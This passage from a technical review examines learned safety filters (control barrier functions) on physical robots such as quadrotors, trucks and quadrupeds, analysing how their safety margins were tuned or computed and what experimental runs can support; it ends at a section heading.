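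The Segway networks learned from rates of change computed by differentiating noisy logs. Pan and colleagues replaced that step with a neural differential equation, in which a network supplies part of the equation of motion. Training starts from one recorded state and numerically integrates the nominal model plus the network's output up to the time of the next recorded state. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded states. Suppose the cart is 0.50 m from the line with a command of −0.5 m/s. The nominal model predicts a distance of 0.45 m a tenth of a second later. If the recorded distance is 0.42 m, the network has to add a drift of −0.3 m/s.

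This method works with samples at irregular intervals, which are common on a real robot. It helps less with noise than it may seem to. With short, equal steps and the simplest integration rule, the prediction error in the state is the error relative to the differentiated data multiplied by the step length, so both methods fit the same network.

Jiahao, Chee and Hsieh (2022) introduced the learning scheme in *Online Dynamics Learning for Predictive Control with an Application to Aerial Robots*. Retraining the network already in use would change the controller that produced the data, so they freeze that network, train a new one on the latest data and add the two outputs. They give older networks less weight and remove the oldest once the queue of networks is full. They note that collecting data for longer before each update delays the update and slows training, while collecting for a shorter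 time makes the new network more likely to overfit. Pan and colleagues kept three networks at a time and trained on the last ten seconds of flight.

Their filter defines h as the squared distance from the centre of the forbidden region minus the square of the minimum permitted distance. Because the command is an acceleration, the filter needs the two-stage construction from the first section. It adds the network's estimate to the nominal model and treats the result as exact, with no margin for error.

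In the simulations, the robot had to follow a circle that lay a metre inside a forbidden sphere, so the filter was always holding it at the boundary while a simulated force pushed it alternately outwards and inwards. After the first 20 seconds, learning had cut the robot's average distance from the boundary from 39 cm to 4 cm. But over the whole run, the robot was inside the forbidden region 52% of the time with learning, compared with 45% with the nominal filter. If a filter has no margin and keeps the robot close to the boundary with small errors in both directions, the robot will be on the wrong side about half the time.

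### Flights beside a tower fan

In the hardware experiment, the quadrotor had to follow a horizontal circle with a radius of 0.8 m while staying at least 1 m from its centre. A tower fan 16 cm outside the boundary blew a stream of air about 55 cm wide across the circle at 18 km/h.

Pan and colleagues compared the learned filters with adaptive filters based on *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2022). This method assumes that the residual equals Y(x)·θ, where Y(x) is a known matrix and θ is a short list of unknown constants, so the filter has to estimate only θ. They tried one Y that makes the wind's push the same everywhere and another that makes it grow with distance from the origin along each axis. Neither can describe a narrow stream of air, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold in these flights. The adaptive filter also repeats its calculation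 over the stored data at every step, which took 10 ms for half a second of data and 32 ms for five seconds. To run at 100 Hz, it could keep only half a second of data, so it had discarded the data from one crossing of the wind by the time the quadrotor made the next.

The results below are averages over ten flights. They cover the two eighths of the circle where the wind had the most effect.

| Filter | Lowest h | Time with h below zero | Average distance from boundary | Same, after first 60 s |
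|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, no wind | 0.03 | 0% | 6.5 cm | 6.4 cm |
| Nominal | −0.34 | 31.1% | 9.0 cm | 8.3 cm |
| Adaptive, position-dependent push | −0.23 | 47.2% | 4.7 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Adaptive, constant push | −0.22 | 45.4% | 4.5 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Learned in flight | −0.55 | 35.3% | 7.1 cm | 4.3 cm |
| Learned beforehand | −0.24 | 15.9% | 4.4 cm | 4.2 cm |

The filter that learned in flight had the deepest violations. If h is the squared distance minus 1, a value of −0.55 puts the quadrotor 33 cm inside the limit, compared with 19 cm for the nominal filter. The filter that learned in flight also spent slightly more time inside the limit than the nominal filter. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the data it needs before it can learn the residual. The filter trained beforehand on 350 seconds of flight spent half as much time inside the limit as the nominal filter, which supports their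 explanation.

They argue that safety improved as the flight went on, and a plotted flight shows h recovering after the first encounters with the wind. The averages are weaker evidence because the distance in the last two columns ignores which side of the boundary the quadrotor is on. A smaller distance means that the quadrotor followed the boundary more closely, not necessarily that it flew more safely. The table does not give the time h spent below zero after the first minute, which would show whether safety improved.

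Pan and colleagues call the slow, noisy start a learning delay. It was long because the quadrotor passed through the wind so quickly. At 0.5 radians per second, it crossed the stream of air in about 1.1 seconds and met it again 6.3 seconds later on the other side of the circle. Training a network of the size they flew took 1.33 seconds on ten seconds of data. A network that began training as the quadrotor entered the wind would therefore have been ready only after the quadrotor had left, and most of its data would have come from still air.

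### Weighted conformal prediction

*Neural Barriers* uses the same kind of network and adds a margin, D, for its error. The filter picks a command that satisfies the barrier condition as long as each component of the residual is within D of the network's estimate. Conformal prediction sets D from the network's recent errors.

The ordinary version needs calibration data that the network has not trained on. The software computes the size of the network's error on each of n samples and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 60%, it takes the error in position 0.6 × (n + 1), rounded up. If the samples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next error has at least a 60% chance of being no larger than this one. The errors can follow any distribution.

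Samples from a flight are not exchangeable, because wind and position change over time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore give some samples more weight than others. *Neural Barriers* uses their scheme as follows:

1. Give the newest error a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², then ρ³ and so on, where ρ is between 0 and 1.
2. Add a weight of 1 for the next error, which is still unknown, and treat that error as infinite.
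3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Sort the errors by size and add up their weights from the smallest error upwards, until the total reaches the target.
5. Use the error at which this happens as D.

Suppose the last five errors in the cart's predicted drift, from oldest to newest, were 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 cm/s. Without weights, the bound for a 60% target is the fourth smallest error, 4 cm/s. With ρ = 0.8, the recent errors, which are larger, count more. The errors up to 4 cm/s then have only 56% of the weight, so the bound rises to 5 cm/s.

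The weighted bound has a weaker guarantee than *Neural Barriers* states. The paper says that the true residual lies within the bound with at least the target probability, but the theorem by Barber and colleagues subtracts a coverage gap from that probability, which measures how much the error distribution has changed. For independent samples and a sudden change k samples ago, the gap can be as large as ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, the value Barber and colleagues use in their experiments, the gap may still be 89 percentage points a tenth of a second after a quadrotor sampled at 120 Hz flies into a stream of air. The theorem then guarantees almost no coverage at the moment when a margin matters most. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions when new data bear no resemblance to old data.

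### Three clocks

Training a network takes far longer than solving a quadratic program, so *Neural Barriers* runs three processes in parallel. The filter computes a safe command 100 times a second, a second process recomputes D 10 times a second, and a third produces a new network twice a second. The first two do not wait for training to finish, so the network can learn from a minute of flight without slowing the filter.

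On the path flown in the experiments, the reference point moves at up to 0.73 m/s. At that speed it travels 7 mm between commands, 7 cm between updates of D and 37 cm between updates of the network. D is meant to compensate for an outdated network. If the wind changes, the network's errors grow, and D should reflect this within about a tenth of a second, well before a corrected network is ready.

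Each new network needs its own calibration data, so the software empties the calibration queue whenever a new network arrives. On the quadrotor the queue could hold 120 samples, about a second of flight, but with a new network every half second it would hold at most about 60. A target of 90% requires at least nine samples, even if they all have full weight, because with fewer the infinite error in step 2 makes up more than a tenth of the total weight. A tenth of a second of flight supplies twelve samples, so the first value of D for each network may be based on a dozen consecutive errors from one short stretch of the path.

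### Two bounds on the residual

Conformal prediction requires the network's error on each calibration sample, but calculating that error exactly requires the true residual, which nobody can measure directly. *Neural Barriers* offers two ways to address this problem.

The first one avoids differentiation. It applies conformal prediction to the predicted state, which the software can compare with the measured state, and then converts the resulting limit q into a limit on the residual:

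error in the residual ≤ ½(L_h·l_h + L_t·l_t) + (L_h + 2)·q

L_t limits how quickly the true residual changes with the state, and L_h does the same for the network. l_t and l_h limit how quickly the actual and predicted states change over time. The argument is that errors in the residual accumulate in the predicted state. A large residual error that could not change quickly would persist long enough to push the predicted state further from the measured one than q allows.

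The prediction's drift depends on how long the error builds up. The proof uses a window of one second. For a window of T seconds, the same steps limit the main part of the error to 2q/T + L·T/2, where L is short for L_h·l_h + L_t·l_t. At T = 1 this becomes 2q + L/2, which hides the division by T. But the method's description defines each calibration error as the error after one sampling step, which was 0.01 seconds in the simulations.

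Suppose the cart's learned drift is wrong by 5 cm/s everywhere, so that all the Lipschitz constants of the residuals are zero. After a hundredth of a second, the predicted position is off by 0.05 cm. With q = 0.05 cm, the formula limits the drift error to 0.1 cm/s, one fiftieth of the true error. Predictions over a full second would give q = 5 cm and a valid limit of 10 cm/s. One-step errors therefore do not support the interval as printed. In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) use similar reasoning to convert a state error into a residual bound, but their formula includes the division by T and is q/T + L·T/2 for large enough errors. They tested it only in simulation.

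The theorem's bound was still very cautious in the team's simulations because the term with the Lipschitz constants was so large. When the simulated force alternated between pulling and pushing, the filter with this bound kept the robot 2.62 m from the obstacle on average. A robust filter with no learned term, which allows for the worst residual within a bound estimated during the run, kept it 1.59 m away. The team knew L_t in the simulation because they had written the force themselves, and they estimated the speeds from experiments.

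The flights used the second bound. It compares the network's output with a finite-difference estimate of the residual:

(next state − current state) / time step − nominal prediction

This brings back the numerical differentiation that the neural differential equation was supposed to avoid. At 120 samples a second, an error of 1 cm/s in the change of velocity between two samples becomes an error of 1.2 m/s² in the estimated acceleration. The team smoothed both the estimate and the network's output with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of how they should evolve. Smoothing reduces noise but can also flatten and delay the sharp change when a quadrotor enters the wind. The calibration errors therefore measure the disagreement between two smoothed signals, and *Neural Barriers* acknowledges that the bound is only as good as the finite-difference estimate. On the quadrotor,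 the team could compare the interval only with this estimate, not with the true residual as they had in simulation, where the state was exact.

### Coverage at one moment and over a flight

With a target of 90%, the true residual may lie outside the interval 10% of the time, or 15 seconds in a 150-second flight. Like the per-step guarantee for the Go2 on the ramp, this guarantee gives no useful probability that a whole run stays safe.

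Cherenson and Panagou partly address this by covering a whole prediction window at once, which lasts half a second in their simulation. But their guarantee is also about the long-run share of windows, so failures can still occur in any particular one.

An error outside the interval causes a violation only if it points towards the obstacle while the quadrotor is near the boundary and lasts long enough to carry it across. The bound is also wider than necessary in some directions, because one D applies to every component of the motion. If the network is uncertain by 1 m/s² about the acceleration, the filter also allows for an unexplained 1 m/s in the rate at which the position changes.

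This slack helps explain why h never fell below zero in any of the ten simulated trials for each kind of force, even though the true residual was inside the interval only 57% to 67% of the time when the network learned during the run. The researchers set the target coverage at 60% because a higher target made the filter too conservative at the start, and they found that 60% was enough to reduce violations. Coverage began below the target and took about ten seconds of data to reach it.

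The margin clearly had an effect. With the alternating force, the 2025 filter spent 52% of the time in the forbidden region and the 2026 filter spent none, although the team had also raised the two barrier constants from 2 to 3. But the interval misses the true residual 40% of the time, so it cannot be the reason every run stayed safe. The team chose the confidence level by looking at how the controller behaved, so this part of the margin was tuned, even though a statistical procedure computed D.

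### Flights in front of three fans

For the flights, the team raised the target to 90% "to prevent collision". Three box fans in a row blew air at 7.62 m/s (27 km/h) along the length of a figure-eight path. Each loop contained an obstacle, and the quadrotor had to stay at least 1 m from each obstacle's centre. The reference path passed about 0.8 m from each centre, so the filter had to push the quadrotor outwards on every lap. Each flight lasted 150 seconds, or about six laps.

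The team flew each filter five times. The depths in the table assume that h is the squared horizontal distance minus 1.

| Filter | Lowest h, average of five flights | Depth inside the limit | Time with h below zero | Average distance from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0.07 | None | 0% | 13 cm |
| Robust | 0.02 | None on average | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Adaptive, position-dependent push | −0.11 | 6 cm | 53.14% | 6 cm |
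| Adaptive, constant push | −0.14 | 7 cm | 53.01% | 6 cm |
| Learned in flight, from 500 samples | −0.23 | 12 cm | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| Learned in flight, from 2,400 samples | −0.01 | 0.5 cm | 0.38% | 16 cm |
| Learned beforehand, stage 1 | −0.03 | 1.5 cm | 0.41% | 14 cm |
| Learned beforehand, stage 2 | −0.05 | 2.5 cm | 1.38% | 12 cm |

The lowest h is averaged over flights, so h could have fallen considerably lower in the worst flight. The robust filter's average is positive, but h was below zero for some of the time, so at least one of its flights must have crossed the limit.

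With either adaptive filter, the quadrotor spent more than half the flight on the wrong side of the safety boundary. Cohen and Belta's method includes a buffer for errors in the estimated constants, but the buffer shrinks as informative data arrive, however poorly the model fits them. A Gaussian process's variance likewise does not depend on the measured values. If the model assumes a constant push, every measurement counts as informative, so the buffer shrinks towards zero even if the real push varies along the path. The filter is then left with almost no margin for error, although its model cannot represent a varying push.

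The two filters that learned in flight differed only in when they began training. One began after 500 samples, or 4.2 seconds, and the other after 2,400 samples, or 20 seconds. Waiting longer reduced the depth of the violation from about 12 cm to half a centimetre and the time below zero from 2.1 seconds per flight to 0.6. *Neural Barriers* reports that the longer wait also made the beginning of the flight more stable.

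The reference path may explain this. It starts between the obstacles, first goes round the one further from the fans, and reaches the side nearer the fans only after 12.6 seconds. A network that starts training after 4.2 seconds therefore has no data from the strongest wind and has to extrapolate when the quadrotor first gets there. In the run where training started later, the quadrotor made its first pass near the fans before the network was switched on, and the network then learned from that pass. Confirming this explanation would require the times of the deepest violations, which the paper does not report. The margin may also have contributed, because the published algorithm starts D at zero, whereas Cherenson and Panagou's algorithm starts with a deliberately large margin and keeps it until a full window of data is available.

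A slow start cannot explain the violations by the filters trained beforehand. In stage 1, the network trained on 150 seconds of flight under the robust filter. In stage 2, it trained on another 150 seconds under the stage 1 filter. With the extra data, the quadrotor flew 2 cm closer to the boundary on average but spent more than three times as long on the wrong side of it.

Among the filters flown in wind, except the one that started after 500 samples, the closer the quadrotor stayed to the boundary, the more time it spent across it. The robust filter was the safest and took the widest detour. Learning reduced that detour by about 10 to 15 cm, a real gain in performance, but the quadrotor spent somewhat more time across the boundary. The team did not fly a robust filter with a smaller bound, set so that it also kept about 16 cm away, so the flights do not show whether learning improves the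 trade-off between distance and safety or just gives a different point on the same curve.

The abstract of *Neural Barriers* claims a guarantee of safety "at all time" under unknown, changing disturbances, though it also mentions a probability bound and smoothness assumptions. The flights do not support the unqualified claim, since every learned filter spent some time below zero. These violations do not contradict the theorem, which applies to one moment at a time, allows for failures, and concerns a different bound from the one used in the flights.

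The researchers attribute poor coverage to a lack of data at the beginning, and their remedy is to train the first network on more data. This explanation fits the difference between the two filters that learned in flight. They write that "safety is preserved throughout the experiment" for the filter trained beforehand. That may be true of the flight they plotted, but it does not match the 0.41% and 1.38% in their table.

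## Where the safety margins came from

The safety margin in *Neural Barriers* was partly tuned and partly computed. Other hardware tests also combined calculation with judgement, so counting tuned margins requires a rule for classifying mixed cases.

### The sample and the rule

Thirteen of the experiments counted here come from the preceding sections. In each, a barrier filter ran on a physical robot, and data supplied the correction to the model, the safety margin, or both. The count excludes the Robotarium filter, because those sections did not cover its hardware results, and *Winning a Won Game*, which used data to learn the barrier itself. Khan and colleagues also learned a barrier, but the count includes their flights because they subtracted an explicit margin from it.

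Four more hardware tests serve as a comparison, the first three of which used no learned model of the robot's motion. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) put an adjustable margin on a truck (*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*). Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used a person's preferences to set a quadruped's margins (*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*). Schilliger, Lew and colleagues (2021) balanced a miniature Segway (*Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC*). Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) protected a Unitree Go1 quadruped with a related kind of filter that replaces h with a neural network trained on worst-case calculations (*One Filter to Deploy Them All*).

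The code for each row depends on what fixed the size of the margin. "Tuned", "estimated" and "verified" mean what they did for the cart's margin in the first section. Two more codes cover the remaining cases:

- None: the filter treated its corrected prediction as exact.
- Mixed: a statistical method did part of the work, and a person set a multiplier, an error range or a risk level without deriving it.

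The probability chosen for a statistical bound makes a row mixed only if the researchers adjusted it to the robot's behaviour or used it as a tuning parameter, because every such bound needs one. Likewise, every barrier filter has an α, so α counts only where the researchers described choosing it as a way to set the risk.

| Platform and source | When learning happened | Source of the margin | Error limits established beforehand? | Runs | Violations |
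|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway, pitch rate (Taylor and colleagues, 2019) | Between runs | None | No | 1 | None |
| Segway, pitch and pitch rate (Taylor and colleagues, 2020) | Between runs | None | No, computed afterwards | 1 | h stayed above the computed floor |
| AMBER-3M biped (Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues) | Between runs | Tuned: wider stones | No | Not reported | Up to 1.9 cm |
| ARCHER hopper (Compton and colleagues) | Beforehand, in simulation | Estimated | No | Not reported | None |
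| Go2 on a ramp (Mestres and colleagues) | Beforehand | Estimated | Partly, from the same course | 5 | 1 run |
| Go2 with drifting odometry (Rober and colleagues) | Beforehand, in simulation | Mixed: learned margin, hand-set error range | Partly, from earlier runs | 10 | No collisions |
| One-fifth-scale car (Fan and colleagues) | During the run | Estimated | No | Not reported | None in the one stop shown |
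| Brushbot (Ohnishi and colleagues) | During the run | Not reported | No | 1 | Several |
| Crazyflie with a learned barrier (Khan and colleagues) | Before or during flight | Mixed: learned variance, hand-set weight | No | 7 settings | None |
| Quadrotor with ORIO | Beforehand | Mixed: learned scatter, α chosen heuristically | No | At least 50 drops, up to 14 flights with a load | None |
| Unitree G1 with SHIELD | Beforehand | Mixed: learned scatter, risk level used for tuning | Partly, from recorded walking | Not reported | None reported |
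| Crazyflie by a tower fan (Pan and colleagues) | During flight or beforehand | None | No | 10 of each | 35% or 16% of the time in the wind |
| Crazyflie by box fans (*Neural Barriers*) | During flight or beforehand | Mixed: conformal bound, tuned level | No | 5 in each of 4 settings | 0.4% to 1.4% of the time |
| Truck (Alan and colleagues) | No learned model | Tuned | Partly, from earlier runs | 3 in each of 9 settings | In 4 settings |
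| Unitree A1 (Cosner and colleagues) | No learned model | Tuned: by preference | No | 30 | Not counted |
| Mini-Segway (Schilliger and colleagues) | No learned model | Tuned: reduced motor voltage | No | 1 shown | None |
| Unitree Go1 (Lin and colleagues) | Beforehand, with an error bound updated during the run | Mixed | No | 100 | 10 collisions |

None of the seventeen rows has a verified margin. Of the thirteen experiments with learned corrections or margins, one had a tuned margin, five had mixed margins and three had estimated margins. Three more had no margin, and one paper did not report the margin's value. Of the four comparison tests, three had tuned margins and one had a mixed margin. Human judgement therefore set at least part of the margin in ten of the seventeen rows.

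These numbers describe only this sample. About half of the rows involve one laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, and some of the codes are debatable. For example, if the permitted failure probability on the Go2's ramp is regarded as a tuned setting, the count is eleven rows instead of ten. The violations column can't be used to rank the methods, because a collision, a foot 1.9 cm off target and a negative h are different events.

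### Margins under other names

The table would show more tuned margins if it counted every setting that acts like one. The most common such setting is the constant α. Raising it makes violations smaller, as it did for the cart, but papers usually list it as a controller parameter rather than as a margin.

Enlarging an obstacle has the same effect as moving the cart's painted line. Much of the clearance that the G1's filter kept around obstacles accounts for the robot's size, but any clearance beyond that absorbs model error.

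Multipliers on an uncertainty estimate are easier to recognise, though they often come with other settings that make the filter less cautious. Lin and colleagues estimate the disturbance on the Go1 from its recent motion. They discard the most extreme fifth of the estimates so that outliers do not make the robot too cautious, then take the mean plus two standard deviations, with both numbers chosen by hand. Their filter also subtracts a calibration margin to cover the network's errors. On simulated data, a margin of 0.22 m left at most 10% of states with an overestimated safety value, 0.49 m left at most 1% and 0.99 m at most 0.1%. They chose 0.49 m as a comfortable trade-off, but used no margin in cluttered rooms.

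In their simulations, such settings greatly affected how often the robot collided. With a planner that walked the robot straight toward the goal, it collided in 8 of 100 trials under the full filter, 55 without the calibration margin, 79 without the disturbance estimate, and 80 with no filter.

Confidence levels can change a margin just as much. If the network's errors in *Neural Barriers* followed a normal distribution, raising the level from 60% in simulation to 90% on the quadrotor would have nearly doubled the margin. The team also smoothed the residual signals. If smoothing removes real disagreement along with the noise, it shrinks the margin and loosens the filter.

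The trust weight in the first Segway algorithm can make the filter more or less cautious, because a low weight is cautious only if the original filter was.

Whether a robot stays safe can depend on how fast its filter adapts. In one simulation in *Neural Barriers*, a force pulled the robot towards the obstacle. An adaptive filter with a carefully tuned gain kept h from falling below zero, but with a gain of 1, h was negative 94% of the time.

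### A truck with an adjustable margin

Alan and colleagues studied the margin itself, using a full-size tractor unit without a trailer that had to keep a safe gap behind another vehicle. The barrier was h = D − ρ, where D is the gap and ρ is the smallest safe gap at the current speeds. When both vehicles travel at 16 m/s, ρ is about 21.5 m, and when both stand still it is 2 m. To make the runs comparable, the researchers recorded the lead vehicle braking hard and sent the same recording to the truck's controller in every run.

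With a standard barrier filter, the truck consistently violated the limit. Its engine and brakes responded late, so the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues doubted that they could derive a useful bound from a model of the brakes. They took 4.5 m/s² from the recorded runs instead and changed the condition to

predicted ḣ ≥ −α·h + (∇h·g)²/ε(h),  with ε(h) = ε₀·e^(λh)

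A smaller ε₀ makes the margin larger everywhere. The constant λ concentrates it near the boundary: with λ = 0.4 per metre, the margin ten metres inside the safe set is a fifty-fifth of the margin at the edge. This adjustable form comes from the 2021 paper by Alan and colleagues. The theorem guarantees that h stays above a floor h*, which solves

h* = −ε(h*)·d̄²/(4α)

where d̄ is the largest disturbance, here 4.5 m/s², and α is 0.1 per second. The truck made three runs with each of nine settings, six of which appear below.

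| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed floor h* | Lowest measured h | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 3 | 0 | −151.9 m | 3.0 m | 6.2 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.45 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

In the first four rows, the theory correctly predicts that reducing ε₀ raises the lowest h. But the floors in those rows are too low to be useful, since they would allow a truck following at 25 m to overrun its limit by as much as 200 m. Setting λ above zero brought the floor within a few metres of the limit and increased the following distance only slightly.

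Yet the floor is a poor guide to which setting will work best. The last row has the highest floor of all nine settings and also the deepest measured violation. The guarantee still held, because the measured −1.3 m is above the floor of −3.8 m. Alan and colleagues needed the road tests to find the settings that kept h positive. Their 4.5 m/s² also came from runs with the earlier filter. A filter that brakes at different moments gives the engine and brakes different commands, which may change the mismatch.

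### Margins chosen by preference

The quadruped in the experiment by Cosner and colleagues, a Unitree A1, had to walk between obstacles that it located with its own cameras. Its filter had four adjustable settings:

predicted ḣ − φ·|∇h·g|² − a − b·|v| ≥ −α·h

Here v is the velocity command. The φ term allows for errors in following that command, while a and b allow for errors in the positions of the obstacles. A theorem shows that large enough values of a and b exist and gives the required sizes in terms of Lipschitz constants.

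Cosner and colleagues used a person's feedback to choose the settings. The robot tried three settings at a time, and the person said which behaviour they preferred and whether each one was safe. A Gaussian process used these answers to estimate how much the person would like untried settings, and the software used the estimates to propose the next three. After 90 simulated runs, the robot made 21 runs indoors and 9 on grass, stopping when the person was satisfied.

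| Setting | α | φ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From estimated Lipschitz constants | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 |
| Preferred in simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Preferred indoors | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Preferred on grass | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

With the first setting, the simulated robot was safe but made no progress towards the goal. Cosner and colleagues attribute this to worst-case constants, but α was also lower, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those constants. At the robot's largest commands, where |v| is 0.5, the allowance for perception errors, a + b·|v|, is about 0.31 in the first row and 0.41 in the last, so the person had not simply reduced it. Most of the relaxation came from α and, on grass, from φ.

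*POLAR* (2022), a later description of the software, says that this kind of tuning finds settings people prefer "while still preserving safety guarantees". The original paper makes a weaker claim, saying that in practice engineers get good performance by conceding theoretical guarantees. Some guarantee does remain, because for any positive φ and large enough a and b, h stays above −d̄²/(4φα), where d̄ is now the largest error in following the velocity command. For the same d̄, the person's choices between the simulation and the grass put this lower bound 3.6 times as far below zero, and nobody had established d̄ for grass.

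### A buffer that follows the error

The margins on the truck and the quadruped do not respond to how well the model is working. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, propose one that does. Their software simulates an ideal copy of the robot alongside the real one. An adaptive controller steers the robot towards the copy while adjusting its estimates of a few unknown constants, such as the stiffness of a spring. The filter then keeps the copy at a distance from the boundary that is at least as large as the gap between the two:

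h(copy) ≥ |h(robot) − h(copy)|

If the cart from the first section is 5 cm from its copy, the copy must stay at least 5 cm from the line, so the cart cannot have crossed the line. As the cart and its copy converge, this buffer shrinks to zero, leaving only a small constant allowance that the designer can make as small as desired.

The method removes the need to guess the size of the buffer, but its proof requires exact measurements of the robot's state and an error of known form, whose unknown constants lie in a known range and do not change. The narrow stream of air from a tower fan does not produce an error of that kind. Fisher and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a mass tethered by a spring and a damper that had to avoid a pillar. The method adapts a few constants and does not use a general learned model.

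Their second method, for robots that respond to commands with unknown strength, does include a hand-tuned function. It controls how gradually the filter changes from its ideal model to its worst-case one near the boundary. A poor choice makes the commands jitter, but under the safety theorem's assumptions the robot stays safe whatever function the designer picks, even zero. On the truck and the quadruped, poor tuning could cause both jitter and unsafe behavior.

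### The case for tuning

Supporters of tuned margins can point out that the tuning is rarely guesswork, because the theory shows which setting to change and in which direction. With λ = 0, the truck's results came in the order the theory predicted, so the search was reduced to one number. An engineer who sees a small violation at ε₀ = 5 knows to try 4, which was enough on the truck.

Verified constants are also hard to obtain, and worst-case estimates of them can make a filter reject every command. The clearest case is the mini-Segway of Schilliger and colleagues, who wanted to guarantee safety between controller updates and derived a condition from limits on how fast the robot's motion can change. The robot moves so quickly that no usable command satisfied the condition. A second method needed a bound on how far discrete updates could push the robot off its ideal path, but the published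 way to compute that bound was also too conservative. So they reserved 1.8 of the motor's 5.4 volts, a figure they call "not exact" but found to work well. When the target position jumped by 0.7 m, the method using this reserve kept the robot safe, whereas with an ordinary barrier condition the quadratic program soon had no solution.

The truck had a milder form of the same problem. At ε₀ = 0.8 with λ = 0, it never came near its limit, but it followed at about 50 m instead of 25 m. Other drivers would fill that gap, and the truck would have to brake again.

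Another advantage of testing a margin on the real machine, which theorists tend to underrate, is that a run includes all the sources of error at once, from late brakes to bad camera images, in whatever combination they occur. A verified bound covers only the errors that someone thought to include, so a bound on a single source of error cannot replace passing this test.

### What clean runs can support

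That test covers only conditions like its own. Every truck run used the same braking manoeuvre and the same unloaded vehicle. With a heavy trailer, the brakes would respond differently, and the remaining clearance could not be predicted from the measured 35 cm. A tuned margin with a formula behind it is a little more useful than a number alone, because the engineer can see from the formula what to measure again. If someone measured a mismatch of 6 m/s² with the trailer, for example, the floor for ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 would move from −4.4 m to −5.3 m.

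The Go1 tests measured the effect of changed conditions. Lin and colleagues ran their filter with five different controllers, ten times each on a normal floor and ten times each with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. The robot collided once in 50 runs on the normal floor and nine times in 50 with the tarpaulin. The normal runs alone would have suggested, with 95% confidence, a collision rate below about 9%. The observed rate with the tarpaulin was 18%, even though the filter re-estimates the disturbance during the run. Without a filter, the robot collided in 48 of 50 slippery runs.

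Even under unchanged conditions, a handful of clean runs supports very little. If a filter fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The short form works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It overstates the limit for small n, so the figures below use the full formula.

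The first Segway experiment had one clean run with the learned filter, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. For the truck, which had three clean runs with one setting, the limit is 63%. For the Go2 with drifting odometry, which had ten trials without a collision, it is 26%. The lowest limit for any learned filter in the table is 6%, from the 50 or more drops with ORIO, but dropping from a hover in a laboratory is a narrow task. A team would need about 3,000 clean runs to support a failure rate below one in a thousand.

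Measured distances can be more informative than a count of passes and failures. Three truck runs that never came within 22 m of the limit are far more reassuring than three that came within 35 cm. Alan and colleagues found their repeated runs with the original filter highly consistent. But runs on the same day, with the same vehicle and the same recorded manoeuvre, also share whatever was unusual about that day, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

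Tuning also adds bias, because the researchers keep the setting whose runs were clean. Suppose nine settings each fail half the time, and each gets three runs. The chance that at least one setting produces three clean runs is 70%. The truck's results were much more orderly than this, but the calculation shows why the runs used to choose a margin cannot also be used to test it. Researchers can avoid this bias by fixing the margin and then counting only new runs. Cosner and colleagues partly did this by trying their final setting on other arrangements of obstacles, but they present those runs in a video and give no count of them in the paper.

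## How filters fail while the model is still being learned

Most of the clean runs counted above came after training had finished. Until then, the filter acts on a model that is partly wrong, and the robot can leave the safe set for several reasons. Only some of these failures have appeared on a real robot:

| Cause | Evidence | Remedies that have run on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| The data cannot separate b from a | Described for real robots, without a published run | Learning only the sum (AMBER-3M) |
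| The new filter reaches unfamiliar states | Hardware flights that fit this cause but do not confirm it | Refitting between runs (AMBER-3M) |
| The correction arrives late | Hardware violations (Crazyflie) | A margin that updates faster than the network |
| No command is certifiably safe | Simulated cars and a simulated quadrotor | None of the methods that gather the missing data |
| Differentiation amplifies noise | Predicted by theory | Smoothing, or learning from states |
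| Data collection is itself unsafe | Hardware violations (Segway, AMBER-3M) | Recording away from obstacles or with a large margin |

### Commands that hide the cause of an error

Suppose a controller drives the cart towards a target at x = 0 with the command u = −2x, and the logged velocity is always off by −x. A drift of b = −x and a motor error of a = 0.5 each explain the data perfectly, because 0.5 × (−2x) is also −x.

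The example now adds a safety line at x = 0.5 m, so that h = x − 0.5, and a filter with α = 1 per second. If the true cause is drift but the network has learned a motor error, the filter commands zero at the line and the drift carries the cart across at 0.5 m/s. The cart stops 30 cm past the line, compared with 25 cm under the nominal filter, so the learned model makes the violation worse even though it has no training error.

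Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues avoided this problem on AMBER-3M by learning only the sum of the two errors, but they did not publish a run that isolates its effect.

A Gaussian process that models both errors at least reflects the ambiguity in its standard deviation, which is small for commands like those in the log and large for others. The filter then becomes more conservative about the commands it may need in an emergency.

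### States missing from the data

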